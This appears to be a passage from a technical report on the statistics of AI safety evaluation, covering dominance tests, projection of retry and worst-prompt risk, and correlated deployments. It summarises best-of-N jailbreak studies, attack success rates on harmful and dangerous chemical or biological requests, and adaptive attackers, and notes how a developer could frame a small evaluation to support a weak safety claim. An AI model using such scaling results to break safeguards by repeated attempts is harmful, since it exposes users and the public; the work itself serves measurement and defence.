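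Comparing two models on the same prompts removes the variation in prompt difficulty that affects both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of Qwen-3.8-27b before and after fine-tuning, the success rate on 104 banking tasks rose from 0.479 to 0.624. The standard errors were 0.030 and 0.034 for the two rates, but only 0.012 for the difference between them.

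As described earlier, the clear single-run gap between these models had almost vanished by 20 attempts. This can happen even when every task improves. If a task's success probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the single-run gap is 0.2, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts rises only from 0.988 to nearly 1. Showing that the models are equivalent at k = 5 would again require a margin, so the lack of a significant difference there is not enough. An evaluator interested in 20 attempts should estimate the difference at k = 20 directly, with its own interval.

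Rare failures require the largest evaluations. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 0.00001 with a standard error of 0.000001 takes about ten million runs. They instead oversample inputs that are likely to cause failures, then reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. On one family of maths problems, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156. The method works because the failures of the models they tested were concentrated on a few kinds of input. An evaluation that uses it to compare models would have to apply the same reweighting when estimating every excess curve.

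### Testing the order itself

Economists developed tests of second-order stochastic dominance to compare incomes and investments. The direction reverses for harm scores, so X is below Y in the increasing convex order when 1 − X dominates 1 − Y. The conclusions a test can support depend on its null hypothesis, the assumption retained unless the data contradict it.

Daniel McFadden proposed an early test in 1989, which *Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions* (2018) describes as the origin of a family of tests. In terms of harm, his null hypothesis is that X's excess curve is nowhere above Y's, and his statistic is the largest observed violation. In *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance* (2003), Barrett and Donald extended this approach to dominance of any order and used simulation and the bootstrap to decide how large a violation must be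 to reject the null hypothesis. Their bootstrap assumes independent samples, an assumption that fails when both models receive the same prompts. *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes* (2003) allows the samples to be dependent. The software package *PySDTest* (2023) makes dominance tests available in Python and Stata.

More recent tests still take dominance as the null hypothesis. *A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance* (Lando and Legramanti, 2023) proposes one based on Lorenz curves, partly because the classic tests are sometimes poor at detecting that dominance fails.

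If dominance is the null hypothesis, a test can refute the order but never establish it. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) calls it "simply wrong" to treat a failure to reject dominance as a guarantee of it. This mistake is especially tempting in safety evaluations. A developer who wants to show that a new model's worst case is no worse than the old one's could make that claim the null hypothesis and run a small evaluation, which is less likely than a large one to find a significant violation.

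Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, take non-dominance rather than dominance as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it leaves only dominance. One version of the test divides the gap between the two curves at each point by its standard error. The tester accepts dominance at the 5% level only if the smallest of these ratios exceeds about 1.645. The test needs no correction for checking many points, because every point has to pass. The paper mainly treats first-order dominance, and Davidson's sequel, which has the same title, extends the method to higher orders.

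Models D and E from the previous section, where E is the more spread out, show how much more this version requires. Suppose an evaluator runs each model once on each prompt in its own separate set of 2,000, and the observed shares happen to match the true ones exactly.

| Threshold | E's expected excess minus D's | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.85 |
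| 0.75 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 | 3.71 |

A test of the null hypothesis that E is below D rejects it because of the large violation at 0.75. A test of the null hypothesis that D is below E does not reject it, but the evaluator cannot yet conclude that D is below E, since the smallest ratio is only 0.85. An even chance of passing at the threshold of 0.5 requires about 7,500 runs of each model, and an 80% chance requires about 17,000. A wide range of results therefore neither refutes the order nor establishes it.

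Davidson and Duclos also show that for continuous distributions no sample can establish dominance over the entire range, because the two curves meet at the ends and the gap there becomes too small to distinguish from zero. A tester can therefore infer dominance only over a restricted range chosen in advance. Ignoring the extremes may be reasonable for incomes, but for harm the upper extreme is the worst case. Graded severity scores largely avoid this problem because they have only a few thresholds to test between 0 and 1. The problem remains for failure probabilities, so anyone making a claim about their order should state the highest threshold that the data support.

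A developer who keeps collecting results after release might prefer a test that stays valid however often someone checks the data. *Betting on Bets* (2026) constructs such tests for the null hypothesis of dominance. Each test works like a bet against the hypothesis, and large winnings are evidence that it is false. For the null hypothesis of non-dominance, the paper shows that no useful bet of this kind can be expected to exist. Continuous monitoring by this method can therefore show that a claimed order is false but cannot directly confirm it.

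### Dominance tests on language models

Nitsure and colleagues applied these tests to language models in work that first appeared in 2023. In their test of almost dominance, the null hypothesis is that the violation ratio exceeds a chosen limit, so rejecting it supports the claim that one model almost dominates the other. This correctly places the burden of proof on the claim of almost dominance, though that claim is weaker than strict dominance.

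Relative dominance ranks models by their average violation ratio. The procedure is to test every pair of models, with a significance level made stricter to allow for the number of pairs, and combine the results into one ranking. With only two models, relative dominance is the same as almost dominance with a limit of one half. One model then always ranks above the other, even if their curves cross, so the method is better suited to ranking models than to supporting a safety claim.

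The instruction-following comparison that put Flan-T5 last covered 12 models. A second experiment measured toxicity in five open models: three sizes of Llama 2, MPT 30b and Falcon 40b. Each model completed about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts ten times each, and an automated service scored the text on six kinds of toxicity. When the service scored only the completions, MPT 30b was the least toxic and the largest Llama 2 was the most toxic. Among the Llama models, toxicity rose with size. Scoring the same completions together with their prompts changed the ranking, moving Falcon from fourth place to second.

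The theorem behind the test assumes continuous scores and independent samples. Ten completions of one prompt are not independent, so treating all 200,000 or so completions per model as independent would overstate how well the ranking holds for new prompts. The theorem also does not cover discrete scores, such as a five-grade severity scale or counts of harmful runs.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) later extended the test for almost dominance to several metrics jointly. This preserves the dependence between the metrics instead of merging them into a single score. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses dominance in training instead of evaluation. Its method pushes the model's whole distribution of safety costs towards first-order dominance over that of a reference model, whereas earlier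 methods constrained only the average cost. In the paper's experiments, this could make models less harmful than training on the average did, while keeping them competitive in helpfulness.

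## Projecting to more uses than were tested

An attacker may send the same request a thousand times, while an evaluation may have run each prompt only 16 times. With n runs per prompt, unbiased estimates of retry risk and recurrence risk exist only for k up to n, so any figure for a thousand retries must be a projection. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a better estimator cannot remove this limit. The data determine only the first n moments of the distribution of P, E[P] through E[Pⁿ]. Adding prompts makes the estimates of these moments more precise but does not determine E[Pⁿ⁺¹].

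### What n runs per prompt determine

The chance of exactly c harmful runs out of n on a random prompt is the average of C(n, c) Pᶜ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᶜ, a polynomial of degree n in P. Every polynomial of degree up to n is a linear combination of these polynomials for c from 0 to n, so the exact distribution of the counts determines the average of every such polynomial. The chance that all k runs are harmless is the average of (1 − P)ᵏ, which has degree k, so the distribution of the counts determines it when k is at most n. For every larger k, Singh and Singh construct two distributions of P that produce the same distribution of counts but different retry risks.

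Running each prompt twice may not be enough to predict the risk over many more runs. Suppose model V never fails on half of its prompts and fails with probability 0.2 on the other half, while model W fails with probability 0.05 on 80% of its prompts and 0.3 on the remaining 20%. For both models, the mean failure probability E[P] is 0.1 and E[P²] is 0.02, so both give no harmful runs on 82% of prompts, one on 16% and two on 2%. Even testing a million prompts twice each could not distinguish them. But over 100 runs of a random prompt, the chance of at least one harmful run is 0.5 for V and 0.995 for W. A third run per prompt could distinguish the models, because all three runs are harmful on 0.4% of prompts for V and 0.55% for W.

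The same limit applies to the convex order of P. Data with n runs per prompt can be used to check the inequality E[φ(P₁)] ≤ E[φ(P₂)] only when φ is a convex polynomial of degree up to n. As with the comparison of counts, a clear failure rules out the order, but passing every check does not usually establish it, because the excess curves are averages of hinge functions (p − t)₊, which are not polynomials. V and W have equal averages for every polynomial of degree up to two, but their excess curves cross. The expected excess over 0.05 is larger for V (0.075 against 0.05), while the expected excess over 0.2 is larger for W (0.02 against 0).

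Two runs per prompt, on enough prompts, can sometimes determine a model's whole distribution of failure probabilities. For example, the earlier model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Two runs of B on the same prompt always agree, which is possible only if every failure probability is 0 or 1. Singh and Singh treat such cases as exceptions on the boundary of what is possible.

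Two models can have the same test results over many runs per prompt and still behave very differently over more runs. Singh and Singh compare a model whose failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with one whose failure probabilities take finitely many values. They choose those values and their weights so that both models have the same distribution of failure counts over 64 runs. The chance that k runs on a prompt are all harmless is 1/(k + 1) for the first model, but eventually falls exponentially with k for the second.

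### Bounds that need no model

An evaluator can still bound the retry risk without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Let q be the chance that a random prompt has no harmful run in n, and let a and b be the lower and upper ends of a confidence interval for q. Singh and Singh use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for a proportion, which here requires only the number of prompts with no harmful run. For k ≥ n, they show that, with at least the same confidence,

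a^(k/n) ≤ E[(1 − P)ᵏ] ≤ b.

If X = (1 − P)ⁿ, then X has mean q and (1 − P)ᵏ = X^(k/n). Since k/n is at least 1, X^(k/n) is a convex function of X, so its average is at least q^(k/n) by Jensen's inequality. The average is also at most q, because X lies between 0 and 1 and raising it to a power of at least 1 cannot make it larger.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts 20 times each and finds no harmful run on 900 of them. The 95% interval for q is about 0.880 to 0.918. For k = 100, the chance that all runs are harmless is then between about 0.53 (0.880⁵) and 0.918, so the retry risk is between 8% and 47%. For k = 1,000, the retry risk is between 8% and 99.8%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about it.

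If q is known exactly, the lowest possible retry risk belongs to a model that either always or never fails on each prompt, and the highest to a model with the same failure probability on all of them. The full table of counts usually excludes both extremes. Singh and Singh therefore also compute the narrowest range that the complete distribution of counts allows. They apply this method to public data from Brown and colleagues, who had Llama 3 models attempt mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times each. A correct answer takes the place of a harmful run. Singh and Singh ask what an evaluation with unlimited problems of the same kinds, but only 16 or 64 attempts at each, could determine about 1,000 attempts:

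| Benchmark and model | Chance that all 1,000 attempts fail | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 0.0673 | 0.000916 to 0.168 | 0.0663 to 0.0683 |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 0.0314 | 0.0000289 to 0.0755 | 0.0308 to 0.0319 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.00214 | 0.00214 to 0.00476 | 0.00214 |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 0.713 | 0.503 to 0.775 | 0.713 |

With 16 attempts, the upper end of the range for the chance that every attempt fails is between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lower end. These factors can mislead readers about retry risk, which depends on the chance of at least one success. In the row with the largest factor, that chance lies between 92.5% and 99.997%, a difference an attacker would hardly notice. In the row with the smallest factor, it lies between 22.5% and 49.7%.

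The ranges are wide partly because of problems with a success probability between about 1/1,000 and 1/16. A model will often fail such a problem 16 times in a row but is likely to solve it within 1,000 attempts. The share of problems in this band is only a rough indicator of how wide the range will be. In the GSM8K data, one problem had a success probability of 0.0013 and all others were above 0.2. The counts from 64 attempts separate that problem from the rest so clearly that almost no uncertainty remains. When Singh and Singh varied only the easy problems in a synthetic set, the relative width of the range changed by a factor of 28 with 16 attempts and by more than 10¹⁶ with 64.

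Real evaluations also have a limited number of prompts. With the same number of problems as the MATH data and 16 attempts at each, the simple bound for Llama 3 8B typically ran from nearly zero to 0.417. An evaluator who wants a useful figure for a thousand retries must either run each prompt many more times or assume something about the distribution of P.

### The beta-binomial model

The usual assumption is that P follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to

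p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive numbers. The mean is α/(α + β). A small α puts many prompts close to zero, and a small β puts many close to one. If runs on a given prompt are independent, the number of harmful runs then has a beta-binomial distribution:

Pr(c harmful runs out of n) = C(n, c) B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. The evaluator chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. These two numbers supply all the moments that the data leave open.

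Suppose a prompt has produced j harmless runs in a row. Under the model, the chance that the next run is harmful is α/(α + β + j), which shrinks as j grows. The chance that k runs are all harmless is the product of the factors 1 − α/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. The logarithm of each factor is close to −α/(α + β + j) when j is large, and these terms add up to about −α log k. The product therefore falls in proportion to k^(−α). The exact expression, with Γ for the gamma function, and its approximation for large k are

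E[(1 − P)ᵏ] = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] k^(−α).

Retry risk is one minus this quantity. With α = β = 1, every failure probability is equally likely, and the exact expression reduces to 1/(k + 1), as in the example with 64 runs.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested the model on attacks. Their method, SABER, predicts the share of requests that would withstand k attempts by multiplying the observed share that withstood all n attempts by (n/k)^α. For example, if 20% of requests withstand 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the predicted share for 1,000 attempts is 0.2 × 0.1^0.37, or about 8.5%.

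The test of SABER covered all 12 combinations of three published attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges, with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests per combination. From random samples of 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Plugging the observed rates into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gave an average error of 12.04 points, because this formula assigns zero risk to any request for which all 100 sampled attempts failed. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the 12 separate errors average 1.66, the figure in the abstract.

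Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, one was exact and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety claim. The largest miss was a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Their statistical check rejected the beta assumption clearly in two combinations and marginally in a third, the one with the largest miss. It did not reject the assumption in the other nine, although 159 requests may be too few to reveal a moderate misfit.

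The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. To cut the share of requests on which every attempt fails by a factor of ten, an attacker needs about five times as many attempts when α is 1.44 and about 4.6 million times as many when it is 0.15. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write at one point that it grows quickly.

An evaluator who accepts the beta assumption also needs fewer runs per prompt. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 total runs, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten runs on each of 1,000 prompts. Without the assumption, ten runs per prompt determine only ten moments, so a projection from ten runs to 1,000 retries depends almost entirely on the assumed beta shape.

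An evaluator who fits beta distributions with equal means to two models will always find a convex order between them, even if the models' true excess curves cross. This is because the cumulative distributions of any two different beta distributions with the same mean cross exactly once, so the one with the smaller α + β is always more spread out. The fitted distributions are useful for a forecast, but they are not evidence that the order holds.

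### Where a fitted curve goes wrong

Under a beta distribution, every prompt has some chance of failing, so retry risk approaches 1 as k grows. If a share π of prompts can never produce a harmful run, retry risk levels off at 1 − π instead. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate group of such prompts. But 100 harmless runs are not enough to distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in 100,000 runs, so the data provide little information about the size of that group.

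Prompts may also come from several populations. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that one term can dominate the curve at small k and another at large k. Suppose the failure probabilities of 98% of prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of the other 2% follow a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 1. At ten runs, the large group contributes 86% of the chance that every run is harmless, but at 1,000 runs the small group contributes 91% of it. An evaluator who extended the large group's curve to 1,000 runs would estimate the chance that every run is harmless at about 0.001, when it is about 0.0105.

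Kazdan and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the success rate over a large number of attempts, k, using mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests with 10,000 recorded attempts each. The beta-binomial fit came closest to the true values. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the success rate and of k often predicted rates above 100%. A third method, which sorts observed rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, consistently underestimated the rate at large k. Kazdan and colleagues also show that their own estimate is not guaranteed to converge to the true value even with unlimited runs, because the true distribution may not be a beta distribution.

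Singh and Singh found errors in both directions when they fitted the beta-binomial model to counts from 64 attempts. For the two MATH models, it overstated the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail by 33% and 43%. For GSM8K, it understated that chance by a factor of more than 85, because a smooth curve fitted to more than a hundred easy problems cannot also fit a single very hard one. For the chance of at least one success, the GSM8K error is again tiny (a predicted 99.999% against 99.8%), while the error for Llama 3 8B on MATH is about two percentage points (91.3% against 93.4%).

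All these projections require each attempt to be a fresh draw with the same probability. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that adapt to earlier responses. The beta-binomial model also handles only yes-or-no outcomes, so projecting severity grades would need a different model.

### Retry risk depends on the safest prompts

The chance that k runs on a single prompt are all harmless, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially in k, but the average of these curves over many prompts can follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average falls in proportion to k^(−b) exactly when the density of P near zero behaves like p^(b−1). For the beta distribution, b is α.

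After k runs, nearly all the prompts that have never failed are ones with a failure probability of around 1/k or less. If the density near zero is C p^(b−1), substituting p = x/k into the average gives

∫ (1 − x/k)ᵏ C (x/k)^(b−1) dx/k ≈ C k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−x) x^(b−1) dx = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

At large k, the growth of retry risk depends on the lower tail of P, meaning the prompts that are hardest to break. A prompt that fails 30% of the time and one that fails 90% of the time will both almost certainly have failed at least once after 100 runs, so the difference between them hardly matters.

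Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against data on jailbreaks of several widely used models with 159 harmful requests. Most of the models had many requests with very small failure probabilities, and the average followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attack succeeded on every request within the sampling budget. It had no group of very resistant requests to slow the curve, so its attack success rate approached 100% faster than any power law. A thick lower tail therefore helps protect a model against an attacker who must break one particular request.

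### The highest failure probability depends on the upper tail

Worst-prompt risk, the expected highest P among k prompts, depends instead on the upper end of the distribution. The weight k uᵏ⁻¹ in the formula for an expected maximum lies mostly on the worst few prompts in every k, so it makes almost no difference whether the safest half fail once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. The number of prompts tested limits this projection, because an evaluation with 1,000 prompts may contain none of the kind that turns up once in 100,000.

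Jones and colleagues project the upper tail with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many draws. They first measure P for every prompt in the evaluation. In most of their experiments the behaviour is a specific harmful sentence or keyword, whose probability they can calculate directly from the model's probabilities for each word. This lets them measure values far too small to show up in repeated runs. They then convert each probability p to a score,

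ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37.

For a broad class of distributions, the maximum of many draws approaches a Gumbel distribution, one of three possible limits. For these distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b with a < 0, once ψ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They then set the share to 1/k and solve for ψ, which gives −(log k + b)/a as their forecast of the highest score among k prompts.

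Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, the line passes through −2.0 at a share of 1% and −1.5 at a share of 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 0.5 to the forecast for the highest score. The highest score in the evaluation itself would be about −1.5, which is a failure probability of 1.1%. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast is −0.5, which is a failure probability of about 19%.

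The forecast is the level that one prompt in k exceeds, which differs from the expected maximum. Even if the forecast is exactly right, the highest of k prompts will exceed it about 63% of the time. A spread can raise or lower this level, as it can any single quantile, so comparing two such forecasts does not test the convex order. To estimate worst-prompt risk, an evaluator would have to average over the whole projected tail.

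Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. For four Claude models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal model fitted to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

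A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to an ordinary safety evaluation. Jones and colleagues estimated each query's probability from 100 or 500 sampled responses instead of calculating it, and counted a response if it contained a keyword from the harmful answer. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and in 75% of cases they were right about whether it would exceed 0.5.

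The upper tail can also matter for fresh-prompt risk, even though that risk depends only on the harm rate μ. If one prompt in 100,000 always fails and the rest each fail once in ten million runs, the rare prompts account for 99% of μ, yet an evaluation of 1,000 prompts would probably include none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore combine the observed probabilities with the projected upper tail. Using 1,000 queries, they forecast this risk for up to 500,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal model. Angell and colleagues made a much shorter projection. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the chance that the highest failure probability among the others would exceed a threshold.

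### When the upper tail is not a straight line

Jones and colleagues assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they projected across at most three orders of magnitude. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast error into three parts. Random variation in the highest scores tends to make a line fitted to ten points slightly too steep, so the forecast is too high on average. Curvature in the true tail can push the error either way. The third part arises when deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that is missing from the evaluation. The forecast is then too low, and the evaluation data can't reveal the error because the fitted line describes only the common kinds of prompt.

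Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. These results make the 34% figure less reassuring, because it came from queries that a single model generated from fixed instructions. Prompts from real users are more varied and more likely to include rare kinds of request.

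Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs safeguards because a model can also become easier to forecast by becoming worse. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, training without the usual safeguards improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

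The method is also unsuited to severity scores that cluster near the top of their scale. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that an automated toxicity classifier gave very different texts almost the same score, just below its maximum of 1. A tail curve fitted to such scores reflects the classifier's maximum score instead of how severe the worst responses are. With a five-grade scale, it is simpler to estimate how often the model's responses receive each grade.

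### Opposite rankings from the two tails

Projections of retry risk and worst-prompt risk can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose model J's failure probabilities across prompts follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 9, and model L's follow one with α = 1/9 and β = 1. Both models have a harm rate of 10%. J has the higher retry risk because only 0.9% of its prompts have a failure probability below 0.001, compared with 46% of L's. L has the higher worst-prompt risk because 7.4% of its prompts fail more than half the time, compared with 0.2% of J's.

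| | Model J | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Retry risk, 100 runs on one prompt | 0.917 | 0.433 |
| Worst-prompt risk, 100 prompts | 0.433 | 0.917 |

L is above J in the convex order, so it must have the lower retry risk and the higher worst-prompt risk. Other pairs ordered this way show the same reversal, but the exact mirror image is specific to L and J.

When the convex order does not hold between two models, knowing which is worse in one tail does not show which is worse in the other. V and W, which two runs per prompt could not distinguish, have the same mean and variance, but W is worse in both tails. Its retry risk over 100 runs is higher (0.995, against 0.5 for V), and its highest failure probability among 100 prompts is almost certainly 0.3, against 0.2 for V.

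An evaluator who wants to project both risks has to divide the runs between them, because the two projections need data on different prompts. Kazdan and colleagues predict success over many attempts by giving each new run to a prompt with the fewest successes so far, which in a safety test means one that has produced the least harm. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers could forecast the highest failure probability more efficiently if they stopped sampling those prompts early and used the runs on the prompts that produce failures most often.

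## When repeated deployments are not independent draws from one distribution

If each of 100 independent runs has a 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful run is 63.4%. Real deployments can break the assumptions behind this figure. Many runs may share a cause, such as one system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) or a document that many agents read. Customers may set up the same model differently, so some deployments are always riskier. The risk may also change over time as attackers learn and developers update the model. A shared cause makes at least one harmful run less likely, fixed differences make it more likely, and change over time can raise or lower the chance.

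### Runs that share a cause

Suppose a company writes one system prompt and runs a model with it 100 times. If some system prompts lead to harm more often than others, a harmful first run is evidence that this prompt is risky, which raises the probability of harm in the second run. For someone who already knows how risky the prompt is, the first run adds no information about the second. The runs are therefore independent given the prompt, but correlated otherwise. The same applies to runs that share a user request, a memory file or a web page.

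Such runs are exchangeable, which means that the probability of a series of outcomes does not depend on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable series of yes-or-no outcomes has the structure just described: a failure probability P is drawn at random, and the runs are then independent with that probability. Singh and Singh note that a finite exchangeable series need not have this structure. For example, a tester might go once through a fixed list of 100 prompts in random order, where one prompt always produces harm and the others never do. The outcomes are exchangeable, but one harmful run rules out harm in all the others, and no shared P can produce that.

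When a shared P exists, the earlier result on retry risk applies, with the cause in place of the prompt. By Jensen's inequality, the chance of at least one harmful run in k is at most 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. The same argument works for severity at every threshold, so the worst of k runs is no more likely to exceed a given score than if the runs were independent.

The expected number of harmful runs is still kμ, but the number varies more. For a given P, it has mean kP and variance kP(1 − P). Averaging this variance over causes and adding the variance of kP gives

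Var(N) = kμ(1 − μ)[1 + (k − 1)ρ], where ρ = Var(P) / [μ(1 − μ)].

Here N is the number of harmful runs and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two runs with the same cause. It is 0 if every cause is equally risky, and 1 if each cause makes either all of its runs harmful or none of them. After one harmful run, the chance that another run with the same cause is harmful is μ + ρ(1 − μ).

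Even a modest ρ has a large effect. The table below compares 100 independent runs with 100 runs that share a cause, for μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, under the assumption that P follows a beta distribution with α = 0.09 and β = 8.91, as in the beta-binomial model.

| | Independent runs | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harmful runs | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.0 | 3.3 |
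| Chance of at least one harmful run | 0.634 | 0.205 |
| Average number of harmful runs when there is at least one | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Chance of ten or more harmful runs | 0.00000008 | 0.029 |

When incidents share a cause, most deployments have none and the rest have several. A developer who watches a few deployments could easily conclude that the model is safer than it is.

The correlation ρ alone does not determine the chance of at least one harmful run in 100. If 9.2% of causes lead to harm in 10.9% of runs and the others never do, μ and ρ are the same as in the table, but the chance is only 0.092. If instead about one cause in 1,000 always leads to harm and the others do so in 0.9% of runs, the chance is 0.595. These are the lowest and highest values that μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1 allow. The range is wide because ρ depends only on the first two moments of P, while the chance of harm over 100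 runs also depends on higher moments.

Survey statisticians use ρ to calculate an effective number of independent observations, k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], which is 9.2 in the example. This number measures how precisely the runs estimate an average. It is not a valid substitute for k in 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, where it would give 0.088, less than half the chance in the table.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for AI agents, mostly with 64 runs per question. It ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require information from several documents, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool-use tasks. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-5 with web search failed 55.8% of the time and had a ρ of 0.629. After one failure, a second run on the same question would therefore fail about 84% of the time. Mustahsan and colleagues call a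 ρ of 0.75 or more good reliability because the agent behaves consistently, but if the behaviour is harmful, the same ρ means that an incident is likely to recur.

These values come from capability tests in which failure was common, so they are a poor guide to ρ for a behaviour with a 1% harm rate. They do show that a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same question would be low for an AI agent.

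### Fixed differences between deployments

The direction reverses when the deployments are independent but each has its own fixed chance of harm. If deployment i has a chance pᵢ of harm, the chance that all k deployments are harmless is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, a product of non-negative numbers with a given average is largest when the numbers are equal. The product is therefore at most (1 − μ)ᵏ, where μ is the average of the pᵢ, so the chance of at least one harmful deployment is at least 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ.

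So the same variation between causes can lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the deployment samples the causes. The table gives the chance of at least one harmful run in 100.

| Chance of harm per run | All runs share one random cause | Each run has its own random cause | Runs cover all causes in exact proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cause | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
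| 10% for a tenth of causes, otherwise 0 | 0.100 | 0.634 | 0.651 |
| 100% for one cause in 100, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.634 | 1 |

In the last column, the causes that occur are fixed. If a provider has 100 customers and one customer's configuration always leads to harm, an incident is certain when each customer uses the model once. The number of harmful runs also varies less than with equal risks, because its variance is kμ(1 − μ) minus the sum of the squared differences between the pᵢ and μ. In the bottom row, the number of harmful runs is always exactly one.

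Fixed differences matter little for the chance of at least one harmful run unless a few deployments are very unsafe, as the rise from 0.634 to 0.651 in the middle row suggests. They matter more to an evaluator who has tested only one configuration and doesn't know the average. In the middle row, nine out of ten configurations would look perfectly safe however many times the evaluator ran them.

The wording of the instructions alone can create a fixed difference. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities whose exact values nobody can look up. Some runs used an original pair of prompts and others a revised pair. In the models tested with both pairs, the revision reduced the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude.

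*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation to separate differences between agent configurations from variation between repeated runs, across 2,160 runs per task. The correlation depends on which configurations the tester includes. On one astronomy task, almost all the runs that made a genuine attempt relied on the same weaker specialist model, so the configurations barely differed in score. A low correlation in such a test is not evidence that a customer's quite different configuration would behave like the ones tested.

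### Change over time

If the risk itself changes, past runs may come from a different distribution from future ones. The clearest case is an attacker who learns from earlier attempts, like the automated one in Anthropic's computer-use test. Suppose attempt j succeeds with probability 0.02% × j if all earlier attempts have failed. The first ten attempts have an average success probability of 0.11%. An evaluator who projected that rate to 100 attempts would predict a 10.4% chance of at least one success, but the true chance is 63.8%.

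If repeated attempts at a request are independent and each has the same probability of causing harm, a harmless attempt never makes harm more likely on the next one. Attempts cannot fit this model if the rate of harm clearly rises over successive attempts among requests that have not yet caused any.

Singh and Singh point out that a single distribution of counts no longer summarises the evaluation when testing is adaptive, meaning that testers use earlier results to decide how many runs to give a prompt. Extra runs on the most resistant prompts can still be worthwhile, but the analysis has to account for the rule that assigned them.

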